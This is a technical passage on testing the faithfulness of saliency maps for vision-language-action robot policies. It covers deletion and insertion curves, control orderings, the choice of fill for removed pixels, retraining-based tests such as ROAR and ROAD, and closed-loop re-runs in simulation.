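A faithful map's deletion curve rises early, so a larger area under the curve is better. The convention for classifier confidence is the reverse, so someone who reuses classifier code and picks the map with the smallest deletion area would pick the worst one. The insertion curve measures how much of the action has recovered, so a larger area is better there too.

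Suppose a frame has four patches, and removing all of them moves the predicted gripper position by 4 cm.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the map's order (cm) | 0 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Distance in a control order (cm) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.50 |

Dividing the map's distances by 4 cm gives 0, 0.75, 0.9, 0.975 and 1. The average heights of the four segments are 0.375, 0.825, 0.9375 and 0.9875, and their mean gives an area of 0.78. With squared distances, the areas would be 0.71 and 0.34, so testers should compare only areas computed with the same distance measure.

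Unlike a probability, an action distance has no upper limit. If a second cup is on the table, hiding the first may send the arm 10 cm sideways, while hiding everything moves it only 4 cm. The normalised curve then reaches 2.5 before falling back to 1, and the area under it can exceed 1, so the tester should also plot the curve in centimetres.

Every prediction on a curve must start from the same noise. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) fixes the noise in this way when it tests how changed instructions affect VLAs. It records the inputs each time the policy plans a new chunk, and later repeats the prediction from the same noise with the original and the changed instruction.

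### Control rankings

An area of 0.78 means little by itself because, in some frames, removing almost any patch moves the action by several centimetres, so every order gives a large area. The map's order has to give a larger area than a control ranking, an order the tester makes without the saliency method.

*New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) shows how misleading a score can be without a random mask for comparison. On an image classifier, a random mask had a deletion score of 0.13, where lower is better. Of the four saliency maps compared, two scored better (0.08 and 0.10), one scored the same, and one scored worse (0.21). The map with the worst deletion score had the best insertion score, 0.85 against 0.31 for the random mask when the starting image was blurred.

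Petsiuk and colleagues report no results for a random order, although an earlier form of the test included one. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) removed 9-by-9-pixel regions from 5,040 images and compared three saliency methods with random removal. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also define a good curve relative to a random one.

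Random order is too weak a baseline for robots, because some simple rules can identify important regions without access to the policy. Four controls cover the most obvious of these rules.

| Control | Order of removal | What a tie with the map suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Average of at least 20 random orders | The scores may contain no information about importance |
| Image centre | Patches closest to the centre first | The map may only reflect where the camera points |
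| Nearest to gripper | Patches closest to the gripper first | The map may only follow the hand |
| Object mask | Patches on the objects named in the instruction first, then the rest at random | The map may add nothing to knowing the task |

The gripper's position in the image can be computed from the joint angles and camera calibration, or taken from a hand-drawn outline. For a wrist camera, the gripper-based order is nearly the same in every frame. Outlines like those *VLA-Trace* uses for its masking tests would also work for the object control. If the object-based order clearly outperforms the saliency map's order, the policy depends on the object more than the map suggests.

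Human-made outlines only set the order of removal here. The policy's action still determines the score, so using them doesn't make the test a measure of plausibility.

Random patches are also scattered, so they leave parts of everything visible, whereas a saliency map's top patches often form one block that hides a whole object. *See like a Robot* (2026) uses two controls of equal size. One moves the mask for the robot and target object to a random irrelevant place, and the other removes the same number of scattered pixels. The robot succeeded in 51.5% of trials with the moved mask and 52.5% with the scattered pixels, so scattering the mask made little difference there. The experiment masked 3D coordinates instead of colours, so the result may not carry over to ordinary images. A random control for a deletion curve should therefore include some orders that remove connected blocks.

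When a policy uses two cameras, the patches from both images belong in one ranking. If the tester deletes patches only from the table camera's image, the policy can still locate the cup in the wrist camera's image, so the deletion curve may be flat even if the saliency map is faithful.

The random-order controls take more computation than the map's own curve. With two cameras and 256 patches each, removing 16 patches at a time takes 32 steps, so twenty random orders require 640 predictions. At the 0.079 seconds per prediction that Zhang and colleagues measured, that takes about 50 seconds per frame. Averaging over several noise draws multiplies that time by the number of draws.

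### Two tests on navigation agents

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran related tests on agents that follow instructions such as "go down the hall and stop by the sofa" through simulated buildings. They scored the words of the instruction rather than regions of the image. They tested six saliency methods on a transformer agent and a recurrent agent, using two sets of routes, R2R and RxR.

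These agents have a memory, so erasing a word at step 5 may have no effect if the agent already used it at step 1. Chen and colleagues therefore erase the words from the start, but force the agent to repeat its original actions until the step they want to test. The agent sees the same views as before, so only the missing words can change its decision. A VLA that remembers earlier frames would need the same procedure.

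Let $I$ be the instruction, $I_k$ its $k$ highest-scoring words, and $a$ the original action. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are

$$\mathrm{COMP}=p(a\mid I)-p(a\mid I\setminus I_k),\qquad \mathrm{SUFF}=p(a\mid I)-p(a\mid I_k)$$

A faithful ranking has high comprehensiveness, because erasing the top words makes the action less probable, and *low* sufficiency, because keeping only those words preserves the action. Two decision-flip measures record how often the chosen action changes after erasing the top words or after keeping only those words. Each of these four measures corresponds to one point on a deletion or insertion curve, not the area under it.

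On R2R routes in unfamiliar buildings, erasing the words that integrated gradients ranked highest changed 48.1% of the transformer agent's decisions, compared with 28.7% for attention. Keeping only the top-ranked words changed 31.1% of decisions for integrated gradients and 47.0% for attention. Integrated gradients did best in most comparisons, although gradient times input did about as well on the recurrent agent. Plain attention usually did worst. One exception was the transformer agent on RxR, where erasing the top words changed slightly fewer decisions for gradient times input than for attention.

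Chen and colleagues also tested words that people had marked as the reason for each step. On R2R routes in unfamiliar buildings, erasing these words changed 36.7% of the transformer agent's decisions, while erasing the same number of words chosen by integrated gradients changed 49.1%. The human choices were therefore less faithful to this agent, although they were more plausible almost by definition.

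The researchers conclude that attention maps are not faithful. Their tables include no baseline for erasing random words, so the results support only the claim that attention ranks words less faithfully than integrated gradients does. Without that baseline, the RxR and R2R results are also hard to compare. Every method scored better on RxR, probably because the researchers erased 23% of each instruction there and only 13% on R2R. They left explanations of the agents' images for future work.

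*Explaining Navigation Decisions* tests image maps and does subtract the effect of random masks. Its faithfulness score is the increase in the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen action when the highlighted regions are masked, minus the average increase for $R$ random masks. The probability for the intact image cancels, which leaves

$$\Delta\mathrm{NLL}_{\mathrm{corr}}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\log p(a\mid x_r)-\log p(a\mid x_{\mathrm{salient}})$$

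where $x_r$ is the input under random mask $r$, and $x_{\mathrm{salient}}$ is the input without the highlighted regions. The main results table reports this score as a percentage in its ΔNLL column. Its precision column instead measures overlap with objects relevant to the instruction, and its F1 column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| | R2R, new method | R2R, Grad-CAM | RxR, new method | RxR, Grad-CAM |
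|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔNLL (faithfulness) | 31.98 | 17.66 | 28.46 | 27.83 |
| Precision (overlap with relevant objects) | 43.70 | 35.91 | 42.41 | 28.62 |
| F1 (both combined) | 36.93 | 23.68 | 34.06 | 28.22 |

On R2R, the new method scores clearly higher than Grad-CAM on faithfulness. If the logarithms are natural, its score of 31.98% means that masking the regions it highlights typically leaves the action about 27% less probable than random masking does, compared with 16% for Grad-CAM. On RxR, the two methods are nearly tied, and the figures are 24.8% and 24.3%. The F1 score hides this tie because it combines faithfulness with plausibility. The new method still leads by almost six points in F1 on RxR, and nearly all of that lead comes from better overlap with the expected objects.

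The study reports no error bars, mask size or number of random masks, so readers can't tell whether a gap of 0.63 points is more than noise. The shape of the masks may also matter. A filter that removes isolated highlights raised the R2R score from 26.61 to 30.82. Those highlights may have been wrong, but the filter also makes the mask more compact, and a compact mask may disturb the agent more than scattered random ones. Random masks with the same shapes as the salient ones would help separate the two explanations.

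### Redundant regions and regions that work together

Suppose only two of a frame's four regions matter. One policy can locate the cup from either region, as with two camera views. Another needs both, perhaps because it compares the positions of the cup and the plate. For both policies, removing all four regions moves the action by 4 cm, and removing only some of them moves it by either 0 or 4 cm.

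| Order | Deletion, either is enough | Insertion, either is enough | Deletion, both needed | Insertion, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regions first | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| One first, the other last | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Average random order | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

When either of two image regions is enough for the policy, a map that finds only one of them does worse than chance on deletion but gets the best possible insertion score. When the policy needs both regions, the results are reversed. A tester who runs only one test may therefore reject a partly correct map or fail to notice that it missed half of what the policy used.

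*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) points out that evaluations often ignore whether a map should show all the relevant information or only a minimal set. Its test removes the *least* important regions first, so a map keeps a good score as long as the remaining regions preserve the output. With the same replacement value, this produces the same images as the insertion test, in reverse order, so it needs no extra predictions.

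*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) shows how sensitivity maps differ from maps of sufficient pixels in photographs containing several objects of the same class. A sensitivity map highlights every object because each affects the output, while a map of sufficient pixels can leave some out. Both can be faithful, since the first identifies pixels that affect the output and the second identifies pixels that are enough to produce it.

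The remedy is to report both the deletion and insertion curves, then remove the few top-ranked regions one at a time and in pairs, and treat any that are redundant with each other as one region.

Adding more measures won't necessarily settle a disagreement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity measures how well the scores predict the size of a change in the output. Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores, so a map with scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 gets the same areas as one with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The measure should match the claim being tested, so a claim that the cup is necessary calls for deletion.

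### Patch size

The size of the removed patches can change which method scores best. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid of a single saliency method on 1,000 ImageNet images. A finer grid improved its deletion score, while a coarser one improved its insertion score. The paper attributes the insertion gain to spread-out maps restoring more secondary information early in the test. It favors deletion, partly because the first few steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

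Resolution matters when comparing an ISS map, which has 7 by 7 squares, with an attention map of 16 by 16 patches. The tester should average both maps over the same regions, remove the same area at each step, and break ties at random. Repeating the test with larger and smaller regions shows whether the same map still scores better. If the ranking reverses, the test has probably measured the maps' resolution more than their faithfulness.

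### Frames in which the image hardly matters

In some frames, the policy predicts nearly the same action whatever the cameras show, for instance while it replays a memorised reach. If removing the whole image changes the predicted action by only 0.2 cm, dividing the curve's values by 0.2 cm makes tiny fluctuations look like large effects.

Suppose a test uses the four-patch frame from earlier and one nearly constant frame, in which the map's area is 0.30 and the control's is 0.50. Averaging the two frames gives 0.54 for the map and 0.50 for the control, so the map scores only slightly higher. Summing the areas in centimetres and then dividing by the total of 4.2 cm gives 0.76 and 0.50. The second calculation gives the nearly constant frame little weight, which is reasonable because the image had little effect to explain.

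The tester should therefore set a minimum effect in advance, such as 1 cm, and start by removing the whole image from each frame. Frames where this has a smaller effect should be left out of the average of normalised curves, but the report should state how many there were. If they make up 40% of the episode, even plausible-looking image maps can't explain much of the policy's behaviour in those frames.

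Comparing raw areas between policies can also mislead. If removing the image moves one policy's action by 4 cm and another's by 10 cm, the raw areas mostly reflect that difference. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* normalises its curves because raw curves aren't comparable between classifiers with different output calibration.

### Maps built to pass the test

Some methods optimise the test score directly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that score well on deletion and insertion, and *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) builds maps to maximise whichever measures the user chooses. ISS is a milder case, because its scores measure almost the same thing as a deletion test with blur.

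Computing a saliency map from deletions is fine if the claim is about deletions. But a good score on the same deletions is weak evidence for any other claim, and the map may depend on details of the test. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the ranking of more than 15 saliency methods depended heavily on what filled the deleted pixels.

A fair test changes the image in a way that the method didn't use. For an ISS map made with blurred squares, the tester could remove whole objects, fill the gaps differently and use new noise draws. If the frame has only a few regions, the tester can also find the best possible order. Ten regions have 1,024 combinations of removed and intact regions, which take about 81 seconds to run at Zhang and colleagues' speed. Comparing a map's score with the best order's score shows how much the map could improve, and whether the difference between two methods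 is large relative to that possible improvement.

### Frames from the same episode

Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so 1,000 frames don't provide 1,000 independent results. If each episode contributes $m$ frames and their results have a correlation of $\rho$ within an episode, the effective number of frames is roughly

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 episodes of 50 frames and a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same episode, the 1,000 frames give about as much information as 39 independent ones. An error bar that treats them all as independent is about five times too narrow. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, the recorded states for each model come from one successful episode, so more frames from that episode couldn't show whether the result holds in another.

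A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results, gives a better error bar. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) groups results by experimental condition when it uses this method to evaluate a system that diagnoses robot failures. The system was 93.9% accurate on 147 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 89.6% to 97.4%.

For a deletion test, the tester subtracts the control's area from the map's area in each frame and averages the differences within each episode. The tester then draws 20 episodes at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and averages their results. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. If the claim covers new tasks as well as new episodes, the tester should resample tasks instead, which usually requires more than a handful of tasks.

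The average can also hide large differences between frames. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) found that such scores were unreliable for the classifier it studied, and advises users to investigate where the variation comes from. Plotting one point per episode, separately for reaching, grasping and placing, would show whether a map outperforms its controls throughout the task or only while the cup is clearly visible.

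## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

Deletion and insertion tests both have to put something where the removed pixels were. If a tester paints a grey square over the cup and the predicted action moves by 4 cm, it may be that the policy relies on the cup, or it may just respond badly to grey squares because its training images contained none. An image with a grey square painted on it is off-distribution, meaning unlike the policy's training data, and the policy's output can be erratic even when the square covers nothing useful.

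Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

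A fill can also make a region look less important than it is. A black patch in the shape of the cup hides the cup's colour and texture but still shows where the cup is. A policy that needs only the position can still reach for the cup, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the policy doesn't use that region of the image.

### What each fill leaves behind

| Replacement value | What it removes | What it can leave | What it adds |
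|---|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | Colour and texture | Outline, and so position and size | A flat shape with hard edges |
| Noise | Colour and texture | Outline | Fine speckle that real scenes rarely contain |
| Blur | Fine detail | Colour, rough shape and position | A soft patch in a sharp image |
| Mosaic | Fine detail | Coarse colour and shape | The edges of the blocks |
| Mean image | Whatever varies between frames | A ghost of anything that usually stands there | Seams, and a smeared robot arm |
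| Mean token embedding | The patch's own token | Traces of the patch in other tokens | A token that may match no real patch |
| Painted-in background | The object and, if done well, its outline | Shadows and reflections | Invented surfaces |
| Removal in a simulator | The object and its shadow, in every camera | Mentions of the object in the instruction | A scene that may itself be unfamiliar |

Blur, which ISS uses, can preserve the information the policy relies on. If a policy finds a red cup by its colour, a blurred red blob may serve just as well, and the cup will get a low score. The mean image fails if the cup stood in the same place in every recording, because the average frame then contains the cup, and replacing the cup with that average changes almost nothing. Swapping in the mean token embedding may not remove all the information about the cup, because the vision encoder has usually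 mixed some of that information into neighbouring tokens by then.

If a simulator is available, the cleanest option is to delete the object from the scene. To test a recorded frame, the tester restores the simulator state for that frame, deletes the cup and renders the images again without advancing the physics, so that anything resting on the cup doesn't fall. The tester can also make the robot invisible to the cameras without moving its joints. Both edits can still produce inputs unlike the training data. For example, a policy trained only on tables with a cup has never received the instruction "pick up the cup" with an empty table.

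### The same robot under three fills

*VLA-Trace* provides the best evidence of how much the fill matters for robots. It hides a region in every camera view throughout an episode and records how often the robot still completes the task. It uses three fills: black, a mosaic, and an estimate of the local background colour. Because these tests are closed-loop, the policy can correct a small error at its next query, so the success rate can stay the same even if individual actions change.

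The table below gives success rates for X-VLA, a 0.9-billion-parameter flow-matching policy, on LIBERO-Goal. With intact images it succeeded in 97.2% of trials.

| Hidden region | Background colour | Black | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 83.8% | 84.4% | 95.6% |
| Gripper | 96.2% | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| Robot without gripper | 92.4% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| Whole robot | 55.8% | 93.4% | 95.2% |

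With the background blacked out, the average success rate was 94.6%. Covering the robot only with black or mosaic would suggest that X-VLA hardly needs to see it, but using only the background colour would suggest that the robot is the most important thing in the image. Sampling error can't explain the difference between these fills. The rates for single tasks are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 trials per task and 500 per average, so the standard error of each average is at most about 2 points.

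The most likely explanation is that a blacked-out arm still has a visible outline, which shows its pose. *VLA-Trace* points out that black can preserve a coarse silhouette and that the background colour weakens it. The other rows fit this explanation. With the background colour, hiding the gripper lowers performance by 1.0 point and hiding the rest of the robot lowers it by 4.8, but hiding both lowers it by 41.4. Either part alone is apparently enough to show where the arm is, as with the redundant camera views discussed earlier.

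Another possibility is that a scene with no visible arm is stranger than one with a black arm. A tester could distinguish these explanations by drawing the black silhouette in the arm's pose from a different moment of the episode. If the action changes to suit the false pose, the policy was using the outline.

The averages also hide differences between tasks. When the background colour covered the whole robot, success ranged from 6% on one LIBERO-Goal task to 100% on two others. On the task that fell to 6%, hiding the target object with the same colour cut success from 92% to 4%. That drop accounts for about two-thirds of the average loss from hiding the target this way.

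For the other three policies, *VLA-Trace* reports the average loss over four LIBERO suites. Each cell below gives the loss in percentage points for replacement with background colour, black or mosaic, in that order. Cells for removing the background itself give only the black and mosaic losses.

| Hidden region | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 76 / 46 / 29 | 48 / 16 / 14 | 60 / 47 / 18 |
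| Gripper | 53 / 7 / 12 | 52 / 9 / 35 | 3 / 2 / 0 |
| Whole robot | 56 / 14 / 19 | 69 / 66 / 67 | 18 / 9 / 4 |
| Background | – / 25 / 8 | – / 30 / 3 | – / 27 / 5 |

Whichever fill is used, hiding the target object does the most damage to π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, and hiding the whole robot does the most damage to OpenVLA. But the fill changes how much the gripper appears to matter to OpenVLA. With the background colour, hiding the gripper does slightly more damage than hiding the target. With black it does about half as much, and with mosaic more than twice as much.

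*VLA-Trace* also concludes that the policies use the layout of the whole scene, because hiding the background lowers average success for every model. That may be true, but blacking out the background lowers success by 25 to 30 points, while replacing it with a mosaic lowers it by only 3 to 8. The background fills most of the picture, so much of the loss with black could come from giving the policy an almost entirely black image. The study did not test a mask of equal size over an irrelevant region, which would help show whether it does.

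The effect of a fill can depend on the policy. When the gripper was hidden in LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeded in 3.2% of trials with the background colour, 79.4% with mosaic and 97.4% with black, compared with 95.6% on intact images. OpenVLA succeeded in 70% of trials on intact images, 72% with black and only 3.7% with mosaic. Mosaic preserves more of the gripper's appearance than black does, so missing information probably doesn't explain OpenVLA's drop. Either the blocks themselves disrupt OpenVLA, or a sharp black outline marks the gripper more clearly than a blocky one.

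### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to deal with strange inputs by making them familiar. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows.

1. Train a classifier and compute a heat map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
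4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels, training five networks at each level.

A saliency map scores well if the new networks' accuracy falls quickly. These networks were trained on images with the same kind of damage, so the fill is no longer outside their training distribution.

Hooker and colleagues illustrate the benefit of retraining with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carry any information. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, misleadingly suggesting that the ranking was reasonable. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they began removing the useful inputs. On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from noisy copies of the image,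 did much better.

The drawback is that the retrained network isn't the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) puts the limitation more strongly, describing ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset.

ROAR can rate a faithful map of a robot policy as unfaithful, because it tests a retrained policy instead of the one the map explains. Suppose a policy steers by the edge of the table and ignores the cup, and a faithful map highlights the edge. The tester removes the edge from every demonstration and trains a new policy, which learns to steer by the cup and succeeds just as often. ROAR would then count against the map because removing the edge did not lower the success rate.

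ROAR also takes a lot of compute. Each saliency method needs 25 training runs, plus maps for the training data. If one LIBERO suite's 500 demonstrations averaged 150 frames each, ISS would need about 108 hours to compute one map per frame. Fine-tuning one copy of the policy on randomly masked frames would take less compute, but that copy, like ROAR's retrained models, is a different policy from the one being explained.

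### Making the mask hard to find

Retraining doesn't solve the problem of the outline, and can make it worse, because the new network can learn what the outlines mean. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier on the masks alone, without the images' pixel values. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on the full images.

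They describe the leak with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the correct class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left side is the information a retrained network can exploit. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the information the mask still adds once the filled image is known.

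Suppose a cup is equally likely to stand on the left or right of an otherwise symmetrical table, and $C$ is its side, which is one bit of information. The tester covers exactly the cup. The remaining pixels reveal nothing about the side, so the first term is 0, and the mask reveals the side, so the second is 1. If the fill is black, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is 0 and the image reveals the full bit. If the fill reproduces the table perfectly, the image looks the same in both cases. Knowing the mask would then add one bit, so the third term is 1 and the image reveals nothing about the side. Such leaks matter more in robotics than in most classification because an object's position is often exactly what the policy needs.

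The remedy proposed by Rong and colleagues is a fill called noisy linear imputation. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other and must be solved together. Adding a little random noise then makes the regularity of the filled pixels harder to detect. A small network trained to distinguish filled pixels from real ones made almost no mistakes when the fill was a fixed colour, but was much less accurate with this method.

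With this fill, retraining made little difference to the ranking of eight saliency methods. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84, compared with 0.15 for a fixed colour. Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining and call the resulting test RemOve And Debias (ROAD). It took 33 seconds per method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. The fill also made the ranking depend less on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. The correlation between the rankings from these two orders was −0.01 when the fill was a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new fill.

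ROAD suits robots better than ROAR because it tests the original policy. But its fill works best for scattered pixels, and a robot test usually removes whole objects. ROAD's equations fill a large hole with a smooth blend of the colours at its rim. This works for a cup on a plain table, but if the mask is a few pixels too tight, the rim lies on the cup and the cup's colour spreads back over the hole, so the tester should enlarge the mask slightly.

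Neither procedure removes the influence of the mask's shape. Blurring a finished heat map can't add information about the model, but when Song, Cha and Seo (2023) applied a Gaussian blur in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Blurred maps produce compact masks, which destroy more information. On bird photographs, networks retrained with a random half of the pixels removed were 71% accurate, but only 28% accurate when the missing half was a single random rectangle. A smooth ISS map could therefore score better than a speckled gradient map without being more faithful.

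### A warning from breast scans

A bad fill can hide real differences between saliency maps, as a medical imaging study shows. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They compared four ways of removing patches on 116 test scans. The scores below are areas under the curve of the classifier's confidence as patches are removed, so lower is better.

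| Removal | Random order | Six saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 to 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 to 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 to 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 to 0.417 |

When the removed patches were filled with black, the saliency maps looked no better than random order, because the model's confidence collapsed whichever patches were removed first. This black was far darker than anything in the test scans. Filling with the darkest value in each scan clearly separated the maps from random order. For a robot policy, the tester should likewise check that the fill, after any rescaling of the pixels, matches a value the camera can produce.

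Poolpol and colleagues say that fixed-intensity fills in general make the maps perform like random masking, but their results with white fill don't support this. They also stress that the best method changes with the fill. The top two, Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted form of attention rollout, swap places, but the gap between them is at most 0.01, well within the reported uncertainty. The classifier was only 57% accurate, and the study covers a single task and architecture. The finding most worth carrying over is the failure of black fill.

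They prefer attention masking, which stops the transformer from using any information from the removed patches and leaves no grey square. A tester could do the same with a VLA, but the masking would have to start in the first layer of the vision encoder, before the patches mix. Because the policy wasn't trained with missing patches, attention masking still needs a control, like any other fill.

### A procedure for choosing fills

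No fill is safe by itself, so the tester should use several that fail in different ways.

1. Choose at least three unlike fills, for instance a grey rectangle somewhat larger than the object, a blur, and a painted-in background or simulator removal. Black, grey and white together count as one.
2. Place a mask of the same size and shape over an irrelevant region in the same camera view, with the same fill. An irrelevant object is better than bare table, because painting table over table changes nothing.
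3. Measure how unusual each masked image is.
4. Subtract the control's action distance from the region's, and compare the difference with a threshold set in advance.

For step 3, the tester can use the policy's own vision encoder. Let $e(x)$ be the average of the image tokens for frame $x$, and let $x_1,\dots,x_5$ be the five training frames whose averages are closest to that of the masked image $x'$. The score is

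$$u(x')=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\lVert e(x')-e(x_j)\rVert$$

The same score, computed on a few hundred intact frames from unused episodes, gives the normal range. A masked frame that scores above their 99th percentile is suspect. A low score is weaker evidence that a frame is normal, because averaging the tokens can dilute the effect of a small but disruptive patch. A high score could also come from either a strange fill or the missing cup, so the control mask needs a score too.

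In an invented example, the threshold is 2 cm and the irrelevant object is a bottle.

| Fill | Cup hidden | Bottle hidden | Difference | Percentile of $u$, bottle hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 4.6 cm | 3.9 cm | 0.7 cm | 99.8 |
| Blur | 0.5 cm | 0.3 cm | 0.2 cm | 88 |
| Painted-in background | 4.2 cm | 0.4 cm | 3.8 cm | 81 |

A workable rule is to set aside any fill whose control moves the action by more than half the threshold, because the fill itself is then changing the action too much. Here that excludes the grey rectangle. If at least two fills remain and all of them move the action by more than the threshold, the tester can call the region necessary. If all of them move it by less, the test found no sign that the region is necessary. If some move it by more and others by less, the tester should make no general claim about the region and should report each result separately,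 because an average of 0.2 and 3.8 cm would describe neither test.

In the example, blurring the cup and painting it out give different results, perhaps because the blurred cup keeps its colour and position and the policy needs nothing more. A stronger blur that spreads the cup's colour across the table would test that explanation, as would removing the cup in a simulator. Until those tests are run, the results support only the claim that painting out the cup moves the gripper target by about 4 cm and blurring it doesn't.

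The same rule applies to comparisons between saliency methods. The tester runs the full deletion curve with every fill that passes its control, and calls one method better only if it scores better with every one of those fills. If the tester instead averaged the areas under the curves in centimetres across fills, the result would depend mostly on the most disruptive fill.

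## Testing a map by re-running the robot

Deletion and insertion tests on recorded frames measure how much one predicted action changes, but people usually want to know whether the robot would still complete the task. A 1 cm error may be harmless in open air but knock the cup over when the gripper is at its rim. If a 4 cm error occurs halfway through a reach, the policy may correct it at the next query, when it receives new images. In a closed-loop test, the robot carries out the altered actions, so all later images depend on them.

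### From one action to a whole episode

A simple model separates the two effects. Let $e_k$ be the gripper's sideways error in centimetres at query $k$, $b$ the new error that a mask causes in each chunk, and $r$ the share of the old error that the policy fails to correct:

$$e_{k+1}=r\,e_k+b$$

Suppose the policy corrects half its error at each query, so $r=0.5$. If a mask at a single query pushes the gripper 4 cm off, the error shrinks to 2 cm, then 1 cm, and so on. A mask that stays on and adds an error of $b=1$ cm per chunk leaves the gripper about 2 cm off. But if that mask also hides what the policy needs to notice its error, $r$ rises to 1, and the gripper is 10 cm off after ten chunks. A test on recorded frames can't distinguish these last two cases because it measures $b$ but not $r$.

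This omission can be deliberate. Zhang and colleagues compute ISS along the expert's trajectory to keep compounding errors out of the score. If masking a high-scoring region leaves task success unchanged, the map may still correctly show which regions affect the next action.

In a deterministic simulator with fixed policy noise, a mask that changes none of the executed actions at any query of the intact run reproduces that run. Masking a region can therefore affect success only by changing an action. The first change may be tiny, and not every changed action affects success.

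How much a changed action matters also depends on the task. *VLA-Trace* ran the same trained π0.5 policy on three suites with the whole robot blacked out. The success rate fell only from 95.6% to 93.6% on LIBERO-Object and from 95.8% to 95.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, but it fell from 75.0% to 30.2% on LIBERO-10, whose tasks typically have two subgoals. Errors have more time to build up in longer tasks, but having two subgoals can't fully explain the drop. If blacking out the robot lowered success on each subgoal as little as it did on a LIBERO-Object task, the policy would keep about 96% of its original success rate on LIBERO-10, but it kept only about 40%.

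### Replacing inputs phase by phase

Kim and Park's method, IMPACT-VLA, scores whole types of input during parts of an episode, such as the wrist camera during the approach, by their effect on task success.

The method starts with a successful run on intact inputs. To find where the behaviour changes, it compares the average of each scaled action component before and after every candidate step $c$:

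$$C_j(c)=\sqrt{\frac{n_L n_R}{n_L+n_R}}\;\left|\bar a_{j,\text{before}}-\bar a_{j,\text{after}}\right|$$

Here $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of steps before and after $c$. For each component, the method keeps the highest-scoring change if its score is above 5. If the gripper command switches once, halfway through an 80-step run, the scaled averages differ by 2 and the score is 8.9, so the method marks a boundary. If the average shifts by only one standard deviation at the same point, the score is 4.5 and the method ignores the change.

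OpenVLA-OFT, the policy in these experiments, receives new inputs only every 8 steps, so the method moves each boundary to the nearest query. For example, it moves a change at step 45 to step 48. It treats changes in several components within 8 steps of each other as one change, and merges any phase shorter than a chunk with its neighbour. The 30 LIBERO tasks each had between three and six phases, most often five.

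Each phase is then divided by input type into four blocks: table camera, wrist camera, robot state and instruction, so five phases give 20 blocks. To test a combination of blocks, the simulator returns to the starting state and the robot tries the task again. In place of each missing block, the policy receives the average image for the suite, the average robot state or an empty instruction. Intact blocks use current inputs instead of stored ones, so if the arm went off course during the approach, an intact wrist camera shows where it is and the policy can react.

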